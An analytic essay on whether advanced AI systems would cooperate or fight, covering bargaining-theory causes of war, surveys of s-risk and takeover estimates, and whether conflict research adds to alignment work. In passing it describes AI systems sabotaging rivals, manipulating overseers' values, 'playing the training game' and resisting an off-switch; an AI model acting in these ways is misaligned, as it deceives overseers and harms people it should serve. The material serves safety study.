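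Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities or better.) The term appears in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series of articles by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The hypothesis is plausible because AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code and bind themselves to keep their promises, which people can rarely do. Clifton's earlier overview for the Center lists five causes of conflict between intelligent agents, and any defence of the hypothesis has to address each of them.

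### Private information

Suppose that A and B each believe they would win a war with probability 0.7. Each expects to get 0.6 from fighting, after costs, and won't accept less, so no split can satisfy both. Fearon argued that two rational sides with the same information would make the same estimate, so they can only disagree if one knows something that the other doesn't, such as how good its weapons are. But both would benefit from sharing what they know, because this would reveal a deal that they both prefer to war. We therefore also need to explain why they don't share it.

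Fearon's answer is that each side also wants a good deal, and so has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, both know a war over it would be a coin toss, and A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. War would cost A 0.1, but A doesn't know whether it would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B will accept no less than 0.4 if its cost is low, but will settle for 0.2 if its cost is high. A can therefore demand 0.6 and be sure of peace, or demand 0.8 and fight if B's cost is low. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 on average. That is more than 0.6, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% chance of war.

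B can't solve this by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say the same thing if they were high. It may have to do something that a weaker side wouldn't dare, such as mobilise its army, which can itself start a war. In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warnings had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to bluff.

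If A could verify B's costs of fighting, it would make a demand that B was willing to accept, so mutual inspection would remove this kind of conflict. AI systems might even find it hard to refuse inspection, because a side with low costs would be happy to prove it, and a refusal would therefore suggest high costs.

But some information is only valuable while it is secret. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan's confidence came partly from good intelligence about Russian weaknesses. If Japan had revealed its plan, Russia could have prepared for it. Similarly, an AI system that had found a flaw in a rival's defences would lose its advantage by revealing the flaw, so it would need a way to prove its strength without showing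 where that strength came from.

Before AI systems have such methods, AI may make private information more of a problem. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* points out that an AI system hidden in an enemy's radar or military communications might go unnoticed, unlike a nuclear explosion in a populated area. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers war between humans and AI systems of roughly equal power. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because test scores do not translate into odds of victory, there have been no earlier wars to learn from, and humans understand little about how AI systems make decisions.

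### Inability to commit

Private information is a poor explanation for wars that continue long after the two sides have learned about each other. Powell cites a count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 39 lasted at least ten years. He also notes that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned what he wanted. In cases like these, both sides may know that a deal would be better than fighting but not trust each other to keep it.

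Powell traced several such cases to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose A and B divide a resource worth 1 every year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. If the odds are even, war is worth 0.4 a year to each side, as before. Now suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.8 next year and stay there. From then on, A could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from fighting, so it will accept no less, leaving B at most 0.36. B does better by attacking now, while it can still expect 0.4 a year. This holds even if A offers B everything this year, as long as B values next year's income at more than about 94% of this year's.

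A would promise B 0.45 a year forever, which would leave both better off than a war now. But B knows that A will be strong enough to demand more next year. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.7, B could expect 0.44 a year and would keep the peace, so whether B attacks depends on the size of the shift. Fearon observed that the declining side attacks because it fears the terms of a future peace, and that it may not expect its rival to attack at all.

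AI could cause unusually large shifts in power. Goldstein thinks AI systems might suddenly gain new abilities, or improve themselves, faster than any state has ever gained power. Human governments could face the same problem with each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Some compromises also shift power. For example, if an AI system agrees to let humans install an off-switch, it will be weaker in every later negotiation.

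A large advantage to attacking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, as before. Each side can then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them that much. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. He doubted that this often causes war by itself, since Europe's powers had lived in peace with the same military technology before July 1914. A first-strike advantage is more likely to narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, so that another cause is enough to start a war.

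Credible commitment would solve these problems, which is the strongest part of the case for super-cooperative AI. If A could bind its future self to accept 0.55 a year, B would have no reason to attack. An AI system might do this by handing control to a successor built to honour the deal. But B would have to check that the successor was in control and that A had not hidden a copy of itself elsewhere.

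### Noisy observation

Two sides can often sustain an agreement by threatening to punish violations, but they must detect violations correctly. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile launch, and the officer Stanislav Petrov judged it a false alarm. *International Races for Risky Technologies (2022)* describes many occasions when similar false reports brought humanity close to nuclear war.

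Even rare monitoring errors can end cooperation. If a monitoring system wrongly reports a violation in 1% of its checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred checks is 63%. If the punishment is permanent, cooperation will probably collapse in that time even though nobody has cheated. Milder punishments would do less damage but make cheating more attractive.

Transparency helps here because a falsely accused side can show that it kept the agreement. It helps less when the information comes late. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each learns only after a delay whether the other has stopped, and each suspects that the other may be irrational and never stop. When this suspicion is strong enough, the firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own). At intermediate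 levels of suspicion, racing to disaster and stopping immediately are both equilibria.

Credible commitment can make false alarms more dangerous. A system that always retaliates makes a very convincing threat, but someone like Petrov, who doubts a warning, cannot stop the retaliation.

### Incompatible commitments

The ability to commit can also cause conflict by itself. Researchers at CLR give the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both might lock in the demand before either finds out. The successors would then demand 120% of the resource between them, and neither could back down.

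The incentive to commit first appears in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will win, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries about agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat unless it is sufficiently concerned about its reputation, so whoever makes the threat first benefits. A child might refuse to give a bully their lunch money to avoid being bullied again, but reputation may matter less when the stakes are high enough.

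Suppose two AI systems get 0.5 each if neither locks in a demand. If only one does, it gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. If both do, they fight, and each gets 0.2. A system that locks in a demand therefore gets 0.1 more than it otherwise would if its rival holds back, and 0.2 less if its rival locks one in too. Locking in a demand is worthwhile when the chance of the rival doing so is less than a third. In one equilibrium, each system locks in its demand with a probability of one third, so they fight one time in nine. Two other equilibria are peaceful, with one system making the demand and the other accepting it, but each system prefers the one in which it gets 0.6.

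More intelligent agents may still not know which equilibrium to expect. Clifton's overview notes that agents can use different criteria to judge whether an agreement is acceptable. For example, one system might consider an equal split fair, while another thinks each party's share should depend on its contribution. Each can understand the other's reasoning perfectly and still insist on its own standard.

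Goldstein describes a related problem in limiting a war that has already started. Human enemies sometimes hold back at conventional boundaries, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no territory or civilians, so it would be harder to find boundaries that both sides recognise. In his example, both sides would prefer a limited war, but each will fight a total war if it expects the other to. Powell considers failures to coordinate a weak explanation of war when a peaceful equilibrium is better for everyone, because rational agents ought to find that equilibrium. This is a good objection to Goldstein's example, where both sides want the same result, but a weaker one to the example of the 60% demands, where each system wants a different peaceful result.

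Transparency would prevent a clash if each system could see its rival's commitment before making its own binding. But it would also make early commitments more rewarding, since a commitment only influences a rival that can see it. Refusing to give in to threats removes the incentive to make them if everyone knows about the refusal in advance. If a rival has already locked in its demand because it expected the agent to give in, the refusal leads to a fight. Safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain in a way that leaves none of them worse off, are one attempt to make such clashes less harmful.

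### Preferences that favour harm

In all of these cases, both sides would prefer to avoid the fight. This may not be true of spiteful agents, which value harming others for its own sake. In the earlier coin-toss war, each side expects 0.4. If each side judges an outcome by its own payoff minus *s* times its rival's, an *s* of 0.5 shrinks the range of acceptable splits from between 0.4 and 0.6 to between about 0.47 and 0.53. If *s* is 1, only an even split is acceptable, and above 1, no split is acceptable to both sides. If only one side is spiteful, the range shrinks but never quite closes, because the other side would still accept a share as low as 0.4 to avoid war.

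Clifton's overview lists four possible explanations for why evolution would produce a preference for harming others even at a loss to oneself. Agents might come to value harming those who deviate from the outcome they want, because punishment deters deviation. A willingness to accept losses in order to harm others might also signal that an agent won't back down in a dispute. Harming outsiders could help a group compete with other groups. Finally, natural selection favours relative success, so it can be worth losing something to make a rival lose more.

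The relative-success explanation works best in small populations. Suppose three animals would each have 10 offspring, and one of them gives up 1 of its own to prevent 5 of a rival's. Its share of the next generation rises from 33% (10 of 30) to 37.5% (9 of 24). In a population of a thousand, the same act would reduce its share from 0.1% to about 0.09%, because nearly all of the benefit would go to the other 998.

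Clifton suggests that some methods of training AI may create similar pressures, particularly when several systems learn by competing with each other. In a two-player game that one side has to lose, whatever helps one player harms the other, so winning doesn't show whether a system has learned to value its own success or its opponent's loss. This is only an analogy with evolution, and a system that wants to beat its opponent in a game may not want to hurt anyone outside it. Clifton considers it an open question how AI systems could come to want harm in ways that cause vast suffering.

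Transparency and commitment cannot remove spite. If both sides are spiteful enough, inspecting each other's code will just confirm that both want to fight. A spiteful agent could also use the ability to commit to make its threats more believable.

### How far the super-cooperative hypothesis goes

Clifton and colleagues similarly think that the abilities to disclose private information and make credible commitments could prevent some kinds of conflict, but are not enough to prevent failures of coordination or conflicts between agents with harmful preferences. The hypothesis is therefore too strong if it rests on these two abilities alone. An AI system and its rivals would also need a shared standard for choosing between deals, and the system would need goals that make a deal worth choosing.

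AI systems might also fail to develop the two abilities in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk series gives two reasons for this. First, adopting technology that makes cooperation easier may be risky while several AI projects are competing for power. For example, a system that opens its code to a rival may expose its weaknesses before the rival has promised anything in return. Second, there may be fundamental computational limits on how well one system can verify what another will do. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that intelligent systems would foresee these problems and avoid irreversible commitments until they had solved them. That seems reasonable for systems that have time to think, but less so for those that expect a rival to commit first.

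The bargaining model also assumes that neither side is overwhelmingly stronger. Goldstein excludes AI systems vastly more powerful than humans, because they would have as little reason to bargain with us as we have to bargain with ants. If one AI system gains that much power over everyone else, there will be no war between equals to prevent, but it could still treat the weaker parties terribly.

### From possibility to probability

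These models show that rational agents can end up in a fight that all of them would rather have avoided, but not how often this would happen, because that depends on numbers that someone has to invent. In the example of the 60% demands, the two systems fight one time in nine if a fight leaves each of them with 0.2. If it leaves them with 0.39, which is barely worse than giving in, they fight about 83% of the time. If the fight is a catastrophe worth −10 to each side, they fight about once in 11,000 encounters. These figures also assume that the systems play the equilibrium in which they choose at random, though they might instead settle on a peaceful one.

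These figures give some support to people who doubt that AI conflict is a priority. The worse a fight would be for the participants, the more careful they are, and in this example the expected loss also falls. But the participants are careful only about losses that matter to them. An AI system with no concern for suffering would not be deterred by the suffering of millions of digital minds, including any it created to carry out a threat.

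The model also doesn't distinguish between kinds of damage. A cost of 0.1 could stand for destroyed factories or for tortured minds, and the bargaining would be the same. Concluding that a war would cause astronomical suffering requires further assumptions about what the agents value, what they threaten and what their technology allows. Like Clifton's overview, the Center on Long-Term Risk series assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. According to the series, most people who disagree probably accept that conflict is logically possible, but dispute how likely it is, how large it would be and how much anyone can do about it.

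## What experts and the public judge about the worst outcomes

No AI conflict has caused astronomical suffering, so any estimate of how likely this is must be a judgement. These judgements come from different people and, more importantly, cover different outcomes.

### 80,000 Hours on outcomes worse than extinction

80,000 Hours prioritises preventing extinction partly because it guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely. It says the risk might be low because there may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, and because agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. But if humanity survived, it would probably keep developing technology and settle space, so the future could be good or bad on an astronomical scale. Better technology also lets people cause more suffering if they want to, and there are precedents for large-scale suffering, such as slavery and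 factory farming.

These precedents are weak evidence about AI conflict. Hostage-taking and torture are closer to what CLR fears. 80,000 Hours says international cooperation would discourage both, but doesn't estimate how often AI systems would do anything similar.

It also gives no figure for "much less likely", and how the two risks compare depends on that figure. Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a future worse than extinction −*k*. Getting the good future instead of extinction gains 1, and getting it instead of the terrible future gains 1 + *k*. If the terrible future is a tenth as likely as extinction, the two risks are equally important when *k* is 9. If it is a thousandth as likely, *k* has to be 999. One advocate of work on s-risks reports hearing the objection that they are a tenth as likely as extinction and so not a priority. Even if that ratio is right, the conclusion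 doesn't follow for anyone who thinks such a future would be more than nine times as bad as a good one would be good.

This tentative guess dates from September 2022, when 80,000 Hours published the profile. It labels the profile's depth "exploratory" and says that so few people study s-risks that it is hard to know how likely they are. By autumn 2026, it listed s-risks under "emerging priorities", with space governance and the moral status of digital minds, and listed loss of control, engineered pandemics and great power conflict among the "core problems". A year earlier, its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) had announced more coverage of new problems that advanced AI could create or worsen.

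80,000 Hours takes neglectedness into account, so a shortage of researchers can make up for a low probability. The "emerging" label therefore doesn't show that anyone there now thinks s-risks are more likely. The organisation is also "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in some ways. It draws on advice from Forethought and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, so agreement among the three doesn't amount to three independent opinions.

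### A response to CLR's agenda from an alignment newsletter

After reading CLR's agenda, the writer of a newsletter on alignment research considered s-risks unlikely but roughly agreed with CLR about where they would come from. The writer thought an AI system without moral concern would have little reason to make people suffer when they could simply not exist, and saw little reason to expect a system with the goal of hurting people. That left conflict and carried-out threats as the most plausible routes to an s-risk.

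The author concluded that the agenda makes sense for people who think s-risks far outweigh other existential risks. For people who think s-risks are worse than extinction, but not overwhelmingly so, the author expected other technical safety research to do more good. An AI system that is merely indifferent to humans seemed more likely and easier to address by technical means. The author could imagine the agenda being quite important for strategy research, but claimed no expertise there.

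This judgement considers likelihood and tractability but not how many people already work on indifferent AI systems, so it could be right about the two problems and still be wrong about where the next researcher should go. The newsletter's other contributor, who summarised the agenda, was more enthusiastic. That contributor worried more about AI systems that meet unfamiliar situations and resist correction, but thought that work on cooperation would be useful in many scenarios and on most value systems.

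One reader objected that, if we take the definition literally, there are many other routes to an s-risk. For example, if an intergalactic civilisation spent 0.01% of its resources on realistic simulations of nature or violent video games, the resulting suffering could vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The author agreed, and restricted the claim to the largest s-risks, in which something optimises for suffering on a wide scale. The reader added that smaller s-risks might be unusually easy to prevent, because a few people who care a lot about suffering could prevail over a majority that only slightly prefers to allow it. If so, some of the best opportunities to reduce s-risks would involve advocacy instead of bargaining theory.

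The response therefore supports CLR's view of how much of the worst risk comes from conflict, but not its view of how large that risk is. If conflict accounts for 80% of the risk, it contributes 0.8 percentage points when the total risk is 1%, but only 0.0008 percentage points when the total is 0.001%.

### What the surveys ask about

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. The details here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses from December 2024. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question combines these two outcomes, and it covers futures in which people are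 powerless but comfortable as well as those in which they are miserable.

Another question in the survey series has an "extremely bad" category, which looks more promising for s-risks. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a prediction market page, reproduces the options, which range from "extremely good" (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (e.g. human extinction). The questions have changed little over the years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round, which had 2,778 respondents, as nearly identical to the previous one.

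Extinction and astronomical suffering both belong in the bottom category, so a respondent who gives that category 5% might put the chance of astronomical suffering anywhere from zero to 5%. Extinction is the only example given, so many respondents may not think of anything worse. The question is about humanity, so someone could reasonably ignore the suffering of animals or digital minds. And because it concerns the overall effect, a respondent could call a galaxy "on balance good" even if one being in a hundred lived in constant misery. In the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of them still gave the bottom category at least 5%. Many researchers therefore take terrible outcomes seriously, but we can't tell from these answers how much of their concern is about outcomes worse than extinction.

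Opinion polls have the same limitation. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026. About 17% thought AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% a moderate one. A respondent who most feared a future of endless suffering could not express that in an answer about humanity's destruction.

### Estimates that break catastrophe into parts

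Some estimates separate AI takeover from extinction. One AI safety researcher recently put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's view that extinction would follow within 300 years about a quarter of the time. Multiplying these gives about a 9% chance of a takeover that leads to extinction and a 26% chance of one that doesn't. These figures don't give the probability of an s-risk, because vast suffering could happen in either case.

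People who work on existential risk disagree about how to classify outcomes that humanity survives. At a summit for leaders in the field in February 2026, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One put extinction below 10% and considered disempowerment much more of a possibility, but noted that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if the preferences people would have on reflection still had a major influence. When the organisers asked where the community should direct more resources, 43 of the 59 chose AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Attendees leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because some expected advanced AI to take longer. 80,000 Hours gives a permanent dictatorship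 as an example of an outcome worse than extinction, so some mainstream effort may already be moving towards reducing s-risks without using the term. But that effort is aimed at tyranny, which better bargaining between AI systems might do little to prevent.

In a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks separately in late 2025. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others reasoned, and revise their answers over several rounds. The panel thought that 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world continues as usual. It rated competitive dynamics, along with weapons and cyberattacks, among the most severe risks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. One participant worried about large numbers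 of linked AI agents in different countries, which nobody would be able to audit.

Experts outside CLR are thus seriously concerned about conflict. But the study's benchmarks for catastrophe included a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. A cyberattack could pass the financial benchmark without causing any lasting suffering, and a million deaths, however terrible, would be far from an s-risk. The five-year horizon also excludes conflicts between AI systems that control whole planets. A high rating for competitive dynamics is therefore some reason to study cooperation, but it provides almost no evidence about the worst outcomes, which matter most to downside-focused people.

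In the 2026 survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters considered several scenarios for AI progress when they estimated particular harms, which partly reveals how much of the risk comes from fast progress. A similar survey could ask how likely astronomical suffering is if several rival AI systems hold power, and how likely it is if only one does. The difference between the answers would be a rough estimate of how much rivalry adds to the risk.

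### Selection, wording and very small probabilities

Even with better questions, survey results would depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The two surveys were worded differently and took place more than two years apart, but much of the gap is probably because worried people are more likely to attend such an event. Other samples may lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field's potential.

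Selection bias is especially hard to avoid for s-risks. Most people who have studied the subject chose to because they consider it important, and those who haven't may be hearing the question for the first time. Critics of the 2023 AI Impacts survey object that it treated AI researchers as having privileged knowledge of the long-term future. This objection seems stronger for s-risks, because someone who trains neural networks knows a lot about how they learn but might know nothing about deterrence or whether digital minds could suffer.

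Wording can change answers greatly, even on questions with a much clearer meaning. Portfolio notes that respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. They gave 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, and the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand the gap. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A person can think a risk is 10% likely and never mention it unprompted, so this low share is compatible with high probability estimates, but the two would give a reader very different impressions.

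Probabilities of a fraction of a percent are even harder to survey. Suppose 99 forecasters say an outcome has a 0.01% chance and one says 10%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 0.11%, and one person contributes 91% of it. Forecasts of AI extinction vary in a similar way. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament produced an estimate of about 3% this century, according to IDM, but participants' answers ranged from around one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, even without the seven people who answered zero. If forecasters disagree this much about extinction, a low median or a high mean for s-risks would be only weak evidence of how large the risk is.

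### How people weigh suffering against happiness

Judging how important an outcome is takes moral weights as well as a probability, and psychologists have studied the weights people use. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, participants thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy members to be good overall, so they gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness. They also thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one, which is evidence against most people holding the asymmetric view that creating happy people has no value.

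If the happy and unhappy people in a population feel equally strongly, someone who needs 60% of them to be happy before the population counts as good gives suffering 1.5 times the weight of happiness. To give suffering 100 times the weight of happiness, which is roughly where Gloor thinks a view becomes clearly downside-focused, they would have to require about 99%. A preference for more happy people than unhappy ones is therefore far from enough to show that the public is downside-focused. One participant in a forum discussion of these ideas suspected that even a twofold difference is within the normal variation among people who think they weigh happiness and suffering equally.

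These intuitions don't amount to a settled moral view. Participants in the same experiments sometimes preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as they were less miserable than the average. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, they more strongly preferred the world with better total welfare. But careful thought doesn't always produce a confident answer. One longtermist who tried to put numbers on each step of their own reasoning ended up close to 50% downside-focused, and had little confidence in the figure.

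Averaging moral weights across people can also be misleading. Suppose half the public gives suffering the same weight as happiness and the other half gives it 1,000 times as much. The average weight on suffering, measured in units of happiness, is about 500. The average weight on happiness, measured in units of suffering, is about 0.5, which means that suffering counts only twice as much. The first average would make the public look strongly downside-focused and the second would make it look close to neutral, although both describe the same values. For deciding between conflict research and alignment, knowing how many people hold each view and how sure they are of it would be more useful than either average.

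## Whether conflict research adds anything to alignment research

Conflict research might not be worth funding even if AI conflict is likely and terrible. If alignment research would prevent the same conflicts anyway, or if nothing could prevent them, an extra researcher working on conflict would achieve very little. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni considered this possibility in their 2022 series for the Center on Long-Term Risk. Leaving governance aside, they compared alignment research with technical work on conflict, such as tools that let AI systems inspect each other, bargaining protocols, and training environments that don't reward spite.

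### When conflict research can make a difference

Clifton and colleagues argue that technical work on conflict can make a difference only if two conditions hold. The first is that AI systems won't always avoid costly conflict by themselves, and game theory suggests several reasons why they might not. The second is that intent alignment is either not enough to prevent unendorsed conflict or not needed to reduce it.

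Conflict caused by AI systems is unendorsed if none of their human principals would approve of it on reflection. If a dictator orders an AI system to invade a neighbouring country, and would still want the invasion on reflection, the conflict is endorsed and the problem is the dictator's motives. But suppose two companies ask their AI systems to negotiate a contract, and the systems commit to threats and end up carrying them out. Neither company wanted this, and a better design might have prevented it.

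A war counts as endorsed if the principals would have approved of it, on reflection, at the time they deployed the system. If their later views were used instead, an AI system could turn an unendorsed war into an endorsed one by gradually changing its principals' values. Clifton and colleagues admit that their definition is vague, because it isn't clear what counts as an appropriate process of reflection.

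Conflict research would add nothing to alignment research if aligned AI systems never fought against their principals' wishes and nobody could influence how misaligned systems fight. If aligned systems might still fight against those wishes, conflict research could help them avoid it, and if people can influence how misaligned systems fight, it could make those systems less dangerous. Either possibility gives the research a purpose, but neither shows that it is a better use of money than alignment research.

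### How aligned AI systems could still fight

We expect an aligned system to ask its overseer before starting a war. It would enter a conflict its overseer doesn't endorse only if it either lacked some ability it needs to cooperate or misunderstood what its overseer wants, and asking the overseer failed to prevent the conflict.

The 2022 series from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes several ways this could happen. Developers might lock in a design that can't solve problems of private information and commitment. For example, a company in a hurry might deploy an AI system that has no way to prove it will keep a promise. In a later crisis, the system could ask its overseer what to do, but by then neither may be able to reassure a rival.

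An AI system might also unintentionally change its overseer's preferences. If it keeps drawing attention to a rival's worst behaviour, the overseer may come to approve of an attack they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseer unable to intervene, and the system might then act on a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

An AI system could easily misjudge what its overseer wants from a negotiation, because people rarely spell this out. The system has to account for how bad the overseer would find a particular war, and for how the overseer would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem, such as whether to put off making commitments. Human feedback may mislead it, because negotiators often commit the "fixed-pie error" of assuming that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. A system trained on their feedback might turn down deals that would benefit both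 sides.

Some people expect good advice to prevent most of these conflicts. In the discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, one commenter points out that every major participant would have superhuman advice. A well-designed AI system would presumably tell its principal if a winner-takes-all struggle would obviously lead to disaster and a cooperative alternative existed. This is a good reason to doubt that aligned systems would blunder into an obviously avoidable war. It is less reassuring when several agreements are possible and each side prefers a different one, because each principal could be warned of disaster and still expect the other to back down.

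*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* makes a more pessimistic argument, motivated by existential risk in general. People want incompatible things, so AI systems that serve different people will have incompatible aims, and may act too fast for human institutions to settle the disputes. The essay concludes that only a democratic process run by humans could resolve these conflicts, because nobody would trust somebody else's AI system to do it. The concern about speed is reasonable, but the conclusion seems too strong. Rival companies already accept arbitrators whom neither controls, and their AI systems might agree on a procedure in a similar way.

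The locked-in design is probably the most plausible of the scenarios, because it requires only haste. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that either AI systems or the humans supervising them might lock in commitments that rule out better ways of bargaining. Requiring an AI to ask a human for permission therefore gives little protection if the human is in a hurry.

### Influencing misaligned AI systems

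It seems difficult to steer the behaviour of an AI system that doesn't share its overseers' aims. Clifton and colleagues agree, especially about details such as how cautiously the system thinks about commitments. But they believe developers may be able to change its preferences in broad ways early in training, such as by making it less spiteful or less inclined to take risks.

The timing matters because a misaligned system may eventually learn to behave well in training only as a means to its own ends, which researchers call "playing the training game". From then on, its good behaviour is little evidence of its goals, and further training may do little to change them. Before that point, the training environment is still shaping those goals, so developers might be able to influence whether they include harming others, even if they can't predict the system's other goals.

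Clifton and colleagues give the example of two AI systems that each guard a vault and report to human overseers. Suppose each would score 8 by doing its job, but one could sabotage the other, lowering its own score to 6 and its rival's to 3. If the overseers keep whichever system scores higher, sabotage guarantees that the saboteur is kept. If they compare each system with a fixed standard, the saboteur loses 2 points. Ending the competition therefore removes a pressure towards spite, whether or not either system reports honestly.

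They compare this with human evolution. An observer of our distant ancestors might not have predicted exactly what people would come to care about, but could have guessed from how our ancestors competed and depended on each other that people would sometimes want to harm or help others for its own sake.

Spite learned in this way is most dangerous when it extends to any opponent. Clifton and colleagues think it is more likely to extend this far if a system trains in several environments that reward spite, because a single rule, "work out what my opponent wants and prevent it", is simpler than a separate rule for each opponent. This guess is reasonable but needs testing on real systems.

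The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes empirical research on how undesirable personas emerge in language models, and conceptual bargaining research on getting AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements. The persona research could be useful even if alignment fails, while the bargaining research probably depends more on AI systems still taking guidance from people.

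### Whether preventing conflict is easier than alignment

Clifton's overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk is right that preventing catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else we want. Any method that achieved both would prevent conflict, so preventing conflict alone can't be harder. But Clifton gives two counterarguments.

Working on alignment as a whole may be the best way to prevent spite in AI systems. A tool that could reveal any of a system's goals would also reveal spite, and researchers might find such a tool sooner by studying goals in general. The two kinds of research already overlap somewhat, since better interpretability (understanding what happens inside an AI system) could help developers find hostile preferences. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that this work is alignment research applied to one kind of bad behaviour.

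Clifton's other counterargument is that preventing conflict after alignment has failed may be harder than making that failure less likely. Even if keeping spite out of an AI system is easier than fully aligning it, developers who have failed to give the system the goals they wanted may have too little control over its goals to do either.

This counterargument is weaker against precautions that developers take before they know whether alignment will succeed. For example, developers can stop rewarding AI systems for beating each other, which does not require control over a misaligned system. The same effort might still reduce conflict more if spent on alignment.

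### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose alignment succeeds with probability 0.7, and severe conflict follows in 2% of the cases where it succeeds and 4% of the cases where it fails. The total risk of severe conflict is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 4% = 2.6%.

Suppose a conflict research programme would remove 10% of the risk from aligned systems and 5% of the risk from misaligned ones. This would lower the total risk by 0.7 × 2% × 10% = 0.14 percentage points in the aligned cases and 0.3 × 4% × 5% = 0.06 percentage points in the misaligned cases, or 0.2 percentage points overall.

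Alignment research instead reduces the risk of severe conflict by making AI more likely to be aligned, in which case the risk is 2% rather than 4%. Each percentage point added to the chance of alignment lowers the risk by only 0.02 percentage points, so matching the conflict programme would require raising that chance from 70% to 80%. A small programme would be very unlikely to achieve that.

The answer reverses if conflict research is much less effective. If it removes only 1% of the risk from aligned systems and 0.5% of the risk from misaligned ones, it lowers the total risk by 0.02 points, which alignment research can match by raising the chance of success by one point. If the same money could raise that chance by 2 points, alignment research would prevent twice as much conflict and also reduce the risk of other harms from misaligned systems.

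Other changes to the assumptions matter too:

| Assumption | Risk removed by conflict research (percentage points) | Gain in the chance of alignment needed to match it (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 0.20 | 10 |
| Conflict research is a tenth as effective | 0.02 | 1 |
| Aligned systems never have severe conflicts | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Nobody can influence misaligned systems | 0.14 | 7 |
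| Aligned AI assistants would later achieve 80% of the benefit for aligned systems anyway | 0.088 | 4.4 |

If alignment research still produces a gain of 2 points, it does better than conflict research when conflict research is a tenth as effective or when aligned systems never have severe conflicts. Conflict research does better in the other three rows. With the original risks, it has to remove at least 2% of the risk from aligned systems and 1% of the risk from misaligned ones to match alignment research. These percentages are small, but nobody has shown that any existing programme would achieve them.

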